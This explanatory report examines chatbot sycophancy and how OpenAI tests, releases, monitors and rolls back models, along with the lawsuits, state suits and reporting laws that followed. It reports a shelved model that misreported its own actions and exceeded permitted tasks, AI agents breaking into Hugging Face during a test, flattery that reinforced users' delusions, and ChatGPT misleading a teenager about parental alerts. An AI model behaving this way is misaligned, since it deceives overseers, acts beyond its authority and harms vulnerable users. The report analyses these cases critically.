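OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September 2026, a month before its planned October release, which is the clearest evidence that the company now blocks launches over behaviour. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests. It sometimes misreported what it had done and went beyond its permitted tasks without checking back. It also wrote better than the model already on sale and was better at complex jobs, according to Digital Trends'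 *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted*. OpenAI had faced roughly the same choice with HH, a version that was better in some ways and worrying in others, but this time it held the version back.

This doesn't prove that flattery would stop a launch, because an AI system that exceeds its authority is closer to the severe risks that could already block a release in 2025. OpenAI also had unusually strong reasons to be careful, since its systems had broken into the website Hugging Face that summer during a cybersecurity test.

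The tests have improved. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy in April 2025. It must have found a way to measure it since, because it later said that GPT-5 had reduced sycophancy by more than two-thirds, as Digital Trends reports. OpenAI was still working on better tests for users in distress when it released GPT-5 in August 2025, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). (A system card is the safety report that a company publishes with a model.) By October 2026 such tests were routine. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) both have sections on mental health, users under 18, and cases that users had flagged.

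One of these tests is MentalHealthBench, the set of 1,215 invented conversations described earlier. For each conversation, two specialists independently wrote criteria for a good reply and a third reviewed them. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, depending on how helpful or harmful the behaviour is. Another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, marks the replies. Diario TI points out that OpenAI designed the test, chose the marker and published the results. If the marker scores warm, agreeable replies too highly, the test could fail to detect that the model being tested gives such replies too readily.

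### Long conversations and hands-on testers

Short tests can miss a fault that develops slowly. GPT-4o went along with the fictional Lee's delusions more readily the longer the transcript was. Software can run longer tests by simulating a troubled user for hours, which puts no one at risk and mostly takes computing time. In long simulated conversations about self-harm, OpenAI's newer models followed its policies in about 99% of replies, compared with 86% for an earlier model, according to Digital Trends. At those rates, a conversation with 100 replies would contain one bad reply on average instead of 14. Someone who talks to ChatGPT every night could still get one within days.

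Outside tests use shorter conversations. Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations, averaging roughly 20 messages each. Lee's transcript was several times as long, and the dated logs that Moore and colleagues studied each covered nearly a year or more. So we can learn little from even this very large test about what happens when someone uses a chatbot for months.

Hands-on testers are comparatively cheap, and they were the only people who noticed HH's fault before launch. Giving them a veto would cause false alarms, since many harmless models feel odd at first. OpenAI promised to block launches based on testers' impressions, but there seems to be no public example of testers stopping a release. Reports on GPT-6.1 Astra describe internal tests but don't mention testers' impressions.

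A milder rule would let a tester's objection delay a launch until someone had measured the behavior in question. For HH, that would have meant a quick test for flattery.

### The GPT-6 Luna update

On 29 October 2026 OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, to make its replies shorter and less flattering. The update also reached Go subscribers and people who weren't signed in. Plus and Pro subscribers kept a different main model and would get Luna only after using up their allowance.

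OpenAI also published an addendum to Luna's system card, which appears in the list on OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page. It reported that the new version made more factual errors than the version of 7 October on all six of the company's measures, though fewer than the model it had used in August. Infobae reports that the error rates appear only in a chart, without figures, but gives these scores from the addendum:

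| Measure | Version of 7 October | Version of 29 October |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (questions about health) | 50.4 | 48.2 |
| HealthBench Hard | 27.2 | 22.8 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.0 | 93.3 |
| HealthBench Professional | 48.2 | 47.4 |
| MentalHealthBench | 51.73 | 48.68 |

The fall on MentalHealthBench is probably real. The standard error of the new score is about 0.97 points. If the old score was equally uncertain, the standard error of the difference is about 1.4, and a difference of 3.05 points would arise by chance about once in 40 times. Shorter replies may explain part of the fall, because they have less room for the things that earn points. But the main HealthBench score takes length into account, and it fell too.

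OpenAI's announcement showed how much worse Luna had become at health questions, but not how much less it flattered people. Infobae cites the website Mixed, which noticed that the announcement included no sample conversations and no comparative results on flattery. With HH, by contrast, OpenAI had measured the improvements but not the flattery.

Companies usually recognize a fault after release. In this case, the company knew about the lower scores beforehand and released the version anyway. Publishing the scores did not shorten the exposure window or reduce the number of people exposed. A free user who asked about a rash on 30 October would have had to find a technical addendum to learn that the model had just become less accurate. Even then, the main ways to avoid it were to pay or to use another chatbot.

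Disclosure helps people who can act on it. Journalists can report the regression, researchers know what to test, and OpenAI can't as easily let the scores fall further without anyone noticing. Disclosure also proves that the company knew about the regression, which may matter in court.

The release may still have been reasonable, because flattery does harm too and the new version made fewer errors than the one people had used in August. Whether it broke OpenAI's promise of May 2025 depends on what "blocking" means, which the promise did not specify. A rule that no version may be worse than the current one would have stopped the update. A rule that every version must clear a fixed minimum might have allowed it, but under that rule a model could get slightly worse with each update.

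OpenAI has done better at keeping its promise to announce subtle changes. Tom's Guide's *Vous trouvez ChatGPT trop lèche-bottes ?* reports that OpenAI told users about Luna's new tone in its release notes. In May 2026, OpenAI had also announced an update to GPT-5.5 Instant that made largely stylistic changes, such as using fewer bullet points.

### Releasing in steps

A staged rollout limits how many people have a faulty version while nobody knows about the fault. How much this helps depends on how the company discovers the fault. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 500 million people use a chatbot every day, and that each day one in a million of those with the faulty version complains. Staff recognize the fault after 100 complaints and need two more days to remove it.

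| | Release to everyone | Release to 1% first |
|---|---|---|
| People with the faulty version | 500 million | 5 million |
| Complaints a day | 500 | 5 |
| Time until staff recognize the fault | About 5 hours | 20 days |
| User-days before recognition | 100 million | 100 million |
| User-days during removal | 1 billion | 10 million |
| Total user-days | 1.1 billion | 110 million |

The staged rollout cuts the total by nine tenths, but all of the saving comes during the two days it takes to remove the faulty version. Before that, the smaller group has the faulty version for longer because there are fewer people to complain. If staff instead ran a measurement that took two days however many people had the version, releasing to 1% would cut exposure by 99%. A staged rollout therefore works much better when the company measures the right thing instead of waiting for complaints.

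OpenAI releases models in steps. 9to5Mac reports that GPT-6 Astra went first to a limited set of organisations, and to paying users over the following days. Those organisations belonged to a cybersecurity programme, so they were well placed to find security problems but unlikely to ask the model for personal advice, such as whether to leave a husband.

OpenAI brought GPT-6 to the chat part of ChatGPT in October 2026, and paying users got it a day before free users, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-6 To All ChatGPT Users*. But paying users got GPT-6 Sol and free users got GPT-6 Luna, so the extra day could reveal little about Luna. One day would also have been too short to catch the fault in HH, because everyone had HH by the Friday and OpenAI did not finish judging it until the Sunday.

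Participants in opt-in trials know they are trying something unfinished, while people in an A/B test may not. But volunteers are probably keener on the technology than most users, so they may not be the best judges of whether a chatbot is too agreeable. OpenAI said in May 2025 only that it planned such trials "in some cases".

The usual objection to caution is that it delays improvements that would help people. This objection is strongest when the improvement is a safety fix. For example, each extra week spent testing OpenAI's October 2025 update would have left people in distress with the worse model for another week. This is a good reason to release safety fixes quickly, but it doesn't extend well to every update. HH's users were waiting for better answers about science and a chatbot that remembered more about them, and few would have come to harm by waiting another two weeks.

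### Monitoring and reports from users

Monitoring a chatbot after release shortens the time it takes to recognize a fault, as it did with o4-mini in June 2025. OpenAI also checks some live answers for accuracy. In 2026 it said that the share of health replies flagged for a possible factual problem had fallen by 71% in two months, according to Search Engine Journal. A system that can detect such a fall could also detect a sudden rise after an update. It would still miss changes in anything it doesn't measure, as OpenAI's investigators missed psychological distress in April 2025.

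User reports cost less to collect, but a user who enjoys the flattery won't send one, and a relative may notice the problem first. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025 and announced in February 2026 that adults would be able to name a trusted contact. Parental alerts send information from the company to the family, but a family that has already noticed a problem needs to contact the company. The woman in the stalking case tried this and, by her account, got little response.

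### ChatGPT for Teens

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections it turns on for accounts it knows or suspects belong to people aged 13 to 17. They include alerts to parents in some high-risk situations and limits on how much ChatGPT acts like a friend. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates media and technology for families, had already been testing ChatGPT on teenagers' accounts that summer. It repeated the tests after the launch, using more than 4,000 prompts in all. Its report, also titled *ChatGPT for Teens*, rates ChatGPT an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18.

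Three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided that 201 of the test's mental health prompts called for a crisis resource, such as a hotline or a doctor. Testers then sent the prompts from accounts registered to 13-year-olds.

| The reply included | Before the launch | After the launch |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| A specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| Any crisis resource | 77% | 74% |
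| Advice to involve a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Urgent wording, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |

The small fall in replies with any crisis resource could easily be chance. The fall in hotline referrals is harder to explain by chance, and it was steepest for depression, from 63% to 3%. ChatGPT also asked questions far less often. Before the launch, almost every reply to these prompts contained at least one question, often to check whether the teenager was in immediate danger. Afterwards, 13% did. When one prompt described a friend who had sent a picture of a cut, said goodbye and stopped answering, ChatGPT did not ask where she was.

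The new protections may not have caused these changes. Common Sense Media acknowledges that OpenAI could have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, and OpenAI did release new models in early August, before the first round was over. The effect on teenagers is the same whichever change was responsible. *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that the results came out on 8 October, so teenagers could have been receiving these weaker replies for seven weeks before the public heard of them.

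Some of ChatGPT's protections worked well. It refused sexual roleplay and generally did not provide methods of self-harm. The clinicians also thought much of its advice was sound.

Common Sense Media tested the alerts by creating more than a dozen new accounts, linking each to a parent's account, and playing four invented teenagers who wrote openly about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders for up to an hour. No parent's account received an alert. OpenAI replied that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work, and added this to its help pages. Common Sense Media stood by its interpretation because it found that some of its accounts had been linked for longer, but it does not say how many.

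Alerts did reach parents from accounts that testers had used for weeks. Two alerts before the launch arrived three hours and three days after the first message about a crisis, and two after the launch arrived within an hour. Common Sense Media infers that alerts depend more on an account's history than on how serious a message is. That is plausible, but four alerts are little evidence, and the older accounts had also been linked to a parent's account for longer. The three-hour delay is a serious gap in any case, because a worried parent might link the accounts the same evening a child is in danger.

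Protections for teenagers also depend on ChatGPT identifying which users are teenagers. Over seven days, testers sent about 1,000 prompts from accounts registered to 19-year-olds. They wrote about middle school and locker combinations, and sometimes gave their age as 13. ChatGPT referred to this age in its replies but never switched the accounts to the version for teenagers.

In another test, a supposed teenager who had not slept for four days was describing voices when ChatGPT interrupted to ask which of two replies the user preferred. If OpenAI uses such choices to compare versions, people who are losing touch with reality help decide which version is better. OpenAI's *Safety* page shows that the company announced new protections for teenagers on 30 October.

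### Privacy

People tell chatbots things they would not tell their families, and some may stop if they think somebody is watching. An alert can also put a person in danger, even when it works as designed. Amara, one of the invented teenagers, lived with an abusive father who could have received such an alert, and she wrote that he would kill her if ChatGPT contacted him.

Privacy is a serious objection to alerting a particular person's family. It is a weaker objection to monitoring for a faulty version, which requires only a count, without names, of how often signs of distress appear under each version. OpenAI already trains its models on teenagers' conversations unless they or their parents opt out, so it would be odd to rule out such a count on privacy grounds alone. People would still have to read a sample of conversations to check the detector, and a company should tell users so.

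Users also need to know what the chatbot will do with information they confide. Common Sense Media recorded ChatGPT telling a 16-year-old's account that it would not contact parents, although the account was linked to a parent's account and alerts were on. A teenager who believed this could confide in the chatbot without knowing that a parent might be alerted.

### Rollback and notice

A faster rollback shortens the time between recognizing a fault and removing the faulty version. OpenAI's rollback of HH in April 2025 took about a day. A company could keep the previous version running for a while after each release, ready to take all users back, though this would require extra computers. It could also decide before a release what would trigger a rollback, such as a 10% rise in conversations with signs of distress. Setting the trigger in advance might save more time than better engineering,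 since OpenAI spent longer deciding that HH was faulty than removing it.

Notifying users after their exposure has ended can reduce only the harm that remains. In April 2025 OpenAI published explanations on its website and Altman posted on X, but many ChatGPT users would never have seen either. The company could instead have sent an in-app message to everyone who had used HH, saying that the chatbot had been agreeing too readily that week and that they might want to reconsider any big decisions. Such a message would cost little to send, though it would worry some people who had used ChatGPT only for recipes.

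Some evidence suggests that warning users could help. Learning about the update's problems led the partner of the teacher on Reddit to switch models, and reading about Brooks made James doubt his own beliefs. These are only two cases, and both people were ready to listen. Someone who trusts ChatGPT more than his family might dismiss a warning from them but take it more seriously if it appeared in ChatGPT.

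## Legal responsibility for harm done before a fix

Fixing a chatbot does not cancel its maker's liability for harm the faulty version has already done. A person injured on a Saturday can sue even if the company restored an older model the following Tuesday. The fix mainly reduces the number of new claims and gives a judge less reason to order a change the company has already made. To recover for the earlier harm, a plaintiff in the United States needs a legal theory that covers it and, usually, evidence that the chatbot caused it.

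### What a plaintiff must prove

Most suits against OpenAI combine several legal theories. The parents of Adam Raine, for example, allege defective design, failure to warn, negligence, wrongful death and unfair competition, according to MLex's *Artificial Intelligence*. The table shows how California law treats the main theories.

| Theory | What the company did wrong | What the plaintiff must prove about causation |
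|---|---|---|
| Design defect | Supplied a product with an unsafe design, however careful it was | The unsafe design was a substantial factor in the injury |
| Failure to warn | Gave no adequate warning of a risk that it knew about or could have known about | The lack of a warning was a substantial factor, for instance because the user would have heeded one |
| Negligence | Took less care than a reasonable company would | The carelessness was a substantial factor in the injury |
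| Consumer deception | Misled customers about the product | For a private plaintiff, that the deception cost them money or property; a state usually needs to show only that it was likely to mislead |

California's standard jury instructions define a substantial factor as one that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm. It must be more than remote or trivial, but it doesn't have to be the only cause, so a user's earlier illness doesn't defeat a claim by itself. But a company's conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it.

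Plaintiffs therefore have to choose carefully which fault to blame. A plaintiff who blamed only HH's extra flattery would have to show that GG would not have done the same harm, and nobody has published evidence of that. Plaintiffs can instead blame GPT-4o's general readiness to agree, and compare it with a safer chatbot that OpenAI could have built. The private plaintiffs have mostly done this. In their petition to bring the California cases together, they complained of heightened sycophancy, persistent memory and human-like mannerisms, not of one bad update.

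California has two tests for a defective design, which its Supreme Court set out in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978). A design is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if its risks outweigh its benefits. Under the second test, once the plaintiff proves that the design caused the injury, the maker has to show that its benefits outweigh its risks. This could help a family that can show what ChatGPT wrote but not how OpenAI weighed its training signals.

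Negligence depends more on what the company knew and did. The Model Behavior team's objections would matter here, since a company that launches a version despite its own testers' doubts looks more careless than one that had no warning. Four of the first eight coordinated suits also allege negligence per se, or negligence based on breaking a safety law. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) reports that all four rely on California's law against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide. The word "deliberately" makes this claim difficult to prove, because the plaintiffs have to connect a chatbot's words to a person's or company's intention.

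OpenAI could also argue that it had no duty to prevent a suicide. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), California's Supreme Court held that a church's counsellors had no legal duty to send a suicidal man to a professional. But the families allege that ChatGPT encouraged suicide, which is worse than failing to prevent it.

The man with the cold-soup café would have a weak case under most of these theories. Product liability generally covers injury to people and damage to other property, not savings lost on a bad business. Under California's Unfair Competition Law, he could recover at most the money OpenAI had obtained from him, such as a subscription fee.

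### Whether ChatGPT is a product

Strict liability for defective design applies to products, and OpenAI argues that ChatGPT isn't one. It made that argument in October 2026, when it asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss three suits over a shooting at Florida State University (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). It also argued that a chatbot isn't liable when someone uses factual information to commit a crime. The plaintiffs amended their complaints, and in November OpenAI asked the court to dismiss those too (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

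The closest precedent concerns another chatbot company, Character Technologies. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed design and warning claims over a teenager's suicide to continue. She treated the app as a product, but only for claims about defects in the app, not about the ideas or expression in it. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, written from the defence's point of view, says the ruling left open whether chatbot apps are products. The case settled before the judge reached the merits.

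That distinction is hard to apply to sycophancy. A missing age check is plainly a feature of an app. A reply that calls a delusion a revelation is expression, but it may come from a training decision that affects millions of replies. The plaintiffs emphasise the training decision, partly because American law protects speech and partly because Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act shields websites from liability for what other people post. Section 230 looks like a weaker defence for a company whose chatbot composes its own answers.

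Even a court that treats ChatGPT as a product may not allow claims for every kind of injury. Mondaq describes a December 2025 ruling in which a court dismissed gambling-addiction claims because New York product liability law requires physical injury. A similar rule could defeat a claim over a delusion that caused no physical harm.

Since January 2026, California has barred companies that developed or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation or argue that the user was partly at fault, as OpenAI does when it says that Adam Raine bypassed its safety filters.

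### Whether a repair is evidence of fault

A company might hesitate to roll back a chatbot if plaintiffs could always treat the rollback as an admission that the earlier version was bad. American courts therefore generally exclude evidence of later repairs when a plaintiff offers it to prove earlier fault. In California, section 1151 of the Evidence Code bars plaintiffs from using a defendant's later precautions to prove "negligence or culpable conduct" in an event that those precautions would have made less likely.

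Section 1151 of California's Evidence Code bars the use of later safety measures to prove negligence or culpable conduct. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the state's Supreme Court held that the section does not apply to strict liability for a defective product. The manufacturer had changed a vehicle's gearbox from aluminium to malleable iron after an accident, and the trial court let the injured man tell the jury about the change. The Supreme Court reasoned that strict liability does not depend on culpable conduct. It also thought a mass producer was unlikely to leave a dangerous product unchanged just to keep evidence from one plaintiff, since it would then face many more injuries and lawsuits. In *Schelbauer v. Butler Manufacturing* (1984), the court applied the same reasoning to warnings added later.

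Federal courts and Florida's courts exclude later repairs as proof of a product defect too.

| Court | Later repair as proof of negligence | Later repair as proof of a defective design |
|---|---|---|
| California state court | Excluded | Allowed |
| Federal court | Excluded | Excluded |
| Florida state court | Excluded | Excluded |

A jury in San Francisco's state court could therefore consider the same change to ChatGPT as evidence of a defect, but a jury in the city's federal court could not. Even where the rule applies, a plaintiff can use a repair to show that a safer design was feasible, if the company denies it, or to challenge a witness's testimony. For example, if OpenAI claimed that it could not have made GPT-4o less agreeable, a family suing the company could use GPT-5 to argue that it could have.

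The rule also protects only repairs made after the injury. OpenAI withdrew HH after Adam Raine died, so the rollback counts as a later repair in his family's negligence claim. Bowen Wan asked about her epilepsy drug nine months after the rollback, so her parents can use it in their suit to argue that OpenAI already knew how dangerous an over-agreeable chatbot could be. Fixing a fault therefore gives a company some protection against claims by people already hurt, but makes the company easier to blame if similar harm happens again.

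Some federal courts, including an appeals court in *Prentiss & Carlisle v. Koehring-Waterous* (1992), have held that the rule excludes the repair but not an investigation of what went wrong. On that view, OpenAI's published explanations of the April fault, including its statement that launching HH was the wrong decision, could be admissible even where the rollback isn't. That possibility gives a company's lawyers a reason to discourage frank explanations, although other companies could learn from them.

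### The private suits

In November 2025, lawyers for several plaintiffs asked the California courts to manage eight ChatGPT cases together. On 3 February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy agreed and included twelve, among them the suits by Adam Raine's parents, Allan Brooks and John Jacquez. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) gives the cases one judge for common questions, but they remain separate claims. OpenAI supported the request. The Raines opposed it, as did the bank representing the estate of Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her and then himself. The order also paused, until a new judge took over, attempts to have the cases dismissed at the outset.

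By August that judge, Ethan Schulman, had approved four lead lawyers and a six-member steering committee for the plaintiffs. The coordinated cases now also name Microsoft as a defendant, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

The advocacy organisation Tech Justice Law and its partners filed four more suits on 14 October 2026 and expect them to join the coordinated cases (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). One concerns a 15-year-old who died by suicide, and two allege psychosis that developed over several months (IT-Online, *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence*, 2026).

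Courts have so far made mostly procedural rulings. On 13 April 2026, federal judge Richard Seeborg ruled that a state-court suit by the estate of Suzanne Adams was not a sufficient reason to dismiss a federal suit by the estate of her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg. According to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, he reasoned that whether ChatGPT caused Adams's death was not necessarily the same question as whether it caused Soelberg's. The two estates may therefore need different proof of causation, even though they rely on the same conversations.

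On the same day, a state judge ordered OpenAI to keep the alleged stalker's account blocked until a further hearing on 6 May (Bloomberg Government, *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*, 2026). His former girlfriend is also seeking punitive damages and orders to stop ChatGPT from offering therapy or producing psychological diagnoses of identifiable people, according to The Decoder.

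The shootings raise a different question of duty, because the injured people weren't using ChatGPT. Families of people killed or injured at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, filed seven federal suits alleging that OpenAI was negligent in not reporting the shooter to the authorities (Michigan Public (2026)). They also allege that the version of ChatGPT the shooter used was defective. The negligence claim concerns OpenAI's decision about an account it had flagged, so the families can make it without proving that flattery changed anyone's mind.

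No court appears to have decided whether ChatGPT was defective or caused any of these deaths. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (1 December 2026) described the families in San Francisco as still finding out whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

### The state suits

Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 1 June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges deceptive and unfair business practices, negligence, defective design, failure to warn, fraud and public nuisance (harm to the health or safety of the community). The state wants damages, orders against misleading claims and against collecting young children's data without their parents' consent, and up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. In Florida, "wilful" includes cases where the company should have known its conduct was unfair or deceptive.

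Penalties of this kind can grow with the number of people exposed, even when nobody can prove how many were harmed. If a court counted one violation for each of a million users, the maximum would be $10 billion. If it instead counted each misleading advertisement once, the maximum would be far smaller. Florida still has to prove causation for its damages claims, and in its negligence count it asserts only in general terms that ChatGPT has caused emotional harm and led to violence and death. On 28 September the state asked for a temporary injunction. Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (2026) lists the request as under deliberation.

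On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. The states share lawyers, and Bernard and Hendrix found long identical passages in the complaints. They mainly allege that OpenAI called ChatGPT safe when it was not. They treat sycophancy as a way to keep people using the product, and some also object to the collection of children's data. Iowa has a separate claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

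The states want civil penalties, damages, changes to how ChatGPT treats young users, and the profits OpenAI made from the people harmed, according to Geo News (2026). One demand would restrict work on self-improving models. Some states also want OpenAI to delete personal information it collected unlawfully from minors (Mint, 2026).

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, responded that no system is perfect and that the company had introduced protections for different ages and would keep improving them. He also said OpenAI wanted to work with the states on rules for the whole industry. According to Outlook India, the states reply that adding safeguards does not establish that the chatbot is now safe enough. They are right, because a safeguard may cover only some users or may fail, as Common Sense Media found with some of ChatGPT's alerts to parents. But an injunction normally requires a continuing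 or likely future violation, so to get one the states will need evidence about the current ChatGPT as well as the version that did the earlier harm. They can seek penalties for past deception without evidence about the current version.

Texas sued on 23 October, also under consumer protection law (Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*). Oregon sued on 17 November for at least $2.035 billion, a figure based on how many children in the state use ChatGPT or have access to it. According to Freedom Bunker's *Oregon Hits OpenAI With $2 Billion Lawsuit That Cites Chilling Chats* (2026), Oregon considers ChatGPT for Teens part of the wrongdoing, arguing that OpenAI "pressed further into the youth market" when it should have pulled back. OpenAI presents the product as a safety improvement.

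California's own suit, of 16 November, is a response to the July break-in by OpenAI's AI agents, not to harm from conversations, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

### Official action over Grok

Governments acted faster over Grok's images than over ChatGPT's flattery, partly because the images were public and many countries already had laws against them. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January 2026 and Malaysia did so on 11 January, before X stopped the Grok account from undressing real people in images on 14 January. Both countries restored access within about three weeks, after X promised further safeguards.

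| Date in 2026 | Authority | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 12 January | Ofcom, Britain | Opened a formal investigation of X; still undecided in October |
| 14 and 16 January | California's attorney general | Opened an investigation, then ordered xAI to stop producing the images |
| 26 January | European Commission | Opened an investigation under the Digital Services Act |
| 26 March | Amsterdam District Court | Ordered xAI to stop producing such images of people in the Netherlands without consent |
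| November | Virginia and Oregon | Sued over sexualised images |

The Dutch court set a penalty of €100,000 for each day of non-compliance. xAI had argued that its new restrictions worked, but shortly before the hearing, the organisation that brought the case showed that Grok could still make a sexual video of a real person. As with ChatGPT for Teens, testing the repaired product was more informative than reading the company's list of repairs.

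American law now sets a deadline for removing some of the harmful content that a chatbot's fault leaves online. Since 19 May 2026, the Take It Down Act has required platforms to remove intimate images shared without consent, including AI-made ones, within 48 hours of a valid request. The person depicted must first find the image and request its removal.

### Duties to report incidents

A lawsuit can take years, whereas a duty to report could alert a regulator within days. The European Union's AI Act and California law both impose such duties, but for different events.

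| Law | Who reports | What they report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of "high-risk" AI systems | Serious incidents | 15 days at most; 10 for a death; 2 for some others |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | Serious incidents | "Without undue delay" |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | "Critical safety incidents" | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury |
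| California's SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbots | Yearly number of referrals to crisis services, and safety procedures | Every year from 1 July 2027 |

Article 73 would seldom apply to ChatGPT, because the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, such as choosing job applicants, does not include ordinary chatbot use. Most of the high-risk rules were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, in most cases until December 2027 at the latest.

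Article 55, which has applied since 2 August 2025, is more relevant. The Commission has been able to fine companies for breaking it since 2 August 2026. Serious incidents include those that directly or indirectly lead to a death, serious harm to someone's health, or a breach of European laws that protect fundamental rights. The EU's code of practice for these models counts serious mental harm as serious harm to health, and sets reporting deadlines of 10 days for a death and 15 for serious harm to health. OpenAI has signed the code, and xAI has signed the part that contains these deadlines.

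Under these rules, a suicide or a delusion that put a user in hospital could qualify, but a false belief that caused no serious harm to health would not. The company must first learn of the case and have reason to suspect its model was involved, which gives it some incentive not to investigate closely. Grok's sexualised images might qualify more easily, as a breach of fundamental rights, because no one would have to prove an injury to health.

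SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, is much narrower. The incidents it covers include a developer losing control of a model in a way that causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Delusions reinforced by a chatbot would almost never count, because they happen in thousands of separate conversations.

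SB 243 is more relevant, but it covers companion chatbots, and OpenAI could dispute whether ChatGPT is one. Its safety rules have applied since January 2026. The yearly reports it requires will count referrals to crisis services, but someone like Allan Brooks, who believed he had broken the world's encryption, might never receive one. If OpenAI released HH today and withdrew it five days later, it would probably not have to report the episode under any of these laws unless it connected the update to a death or a serious illness.

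## Whether a corrected failure counts as a success

OpenAI uses the term "iterative deployment" for its practice of releasing a system, watching how people use it and repairing what goes wrong. It defended the practice in *How we think about safety and alignment* in early 2025, a few weeks before HH. If that defence is right, the safety process is working when the company finds and removes a fault within days.

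### The case for learning from use

OpenAI used to expect highly capable AI to arrive in a sudden jump. A company that expects a jump can only practise for it by treating weak systems as though they were dangerous, as OpenAI did in 2019 with GPT-2, an early text generator that it at first declined to release in full. It now expects a long series of systems, each somewhat more useful than the last, so it thinks the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one. On this view, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety", and it also lets people benefit from the systems and gives society time to adapt.

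Testing misses some faults that seem obvious afterwards. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give several examples. Microsoft's Bing chatbot behaved erratically in long conversations, evidently because its developers had not expected anyone to talk to it for more than a few turns. Google had apparently never tested its Gemini image generator on historical figures. A tool from the company Epic for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which can't help a doctor who hasn't noticed the sepsis yet.

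Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that trying to identify every risk before release is poorly suited to AI. They recommend resilience, which means preparing to limit the damage when something goes wrong.

Early faults also tend to do less damage. A flattering chatbot could tell the man with the cold-soup café that he was a visionary, but he still had to sign the lease himself. An AI agent with the same fault and access to his bank account could have signed it for him. If companies are going to learn about sycophancy from failures that harm users, it is better that they learn from a chatbot's. The repairs were also fast by the standards of most products. OpenAI replaced HH in about five days, and xAI silenced Grok after 16 hours. A company that waited until it was sure no faults remained would never release anything, and its users would get none of the product's benefits.

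But Narayanan and Kapoor's argument for learning from use is conditional on that use expanding gradually, and OpenAI rolled HH out in two days to a service with half a billion weekly users. They point out that self-driving cars improved through repeated rounds of driving and redesign, which took more than two decades because safety limited how much bigger each round could be than the last. They also think societies should not allow companies to scale up experiments on people rapidly. In a follow-up essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they observe that new technology used to reach people slowly, which gave them some time to learn about it, and that AI companies have removed this buffer.

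### Who pays for the lesson

Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, called OpenAI's approach "reckless experimenting on the public" in comments to Nolan (2025) for *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*.

Unlike people who join a drug trial, HH's users didn't know they were in a trial, because OpenAI made HH the default without announcing it. One answer is that the people who take the risk also share the benefits. Anyone who uses ChatGPT today has a better product because the company found faults in other people's conversations, and most users would probably accept a very small risk in return.

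This answer works better for some people than for others. The risk from a flattering chatbot falls mostly on people who are prone to delusions or already in trouble, while the benefits go to everyone. The answer fails completely for the women whom Grok undressed in images, many of whom may never have used it, because they got nothing in return and nobody had asked them.

Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, complained instead that the company's statement set a burden of proof under which "you need overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers" to act on a concern, and otherwise you keep releasing products. He was writing about advanced AI in general, but his description fits the decision to launch HH quite well, since the company gave the testers' unease less weight than good scores.

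Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a company releases models often, with minor changes each time. He doubted that OpenAI's future systems would fit this description. HH did fit it, since OpenAI expected the update to be fairly subtle, but the fault still reached nearly everyone. A week later, OpenAI itself wrote that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch".

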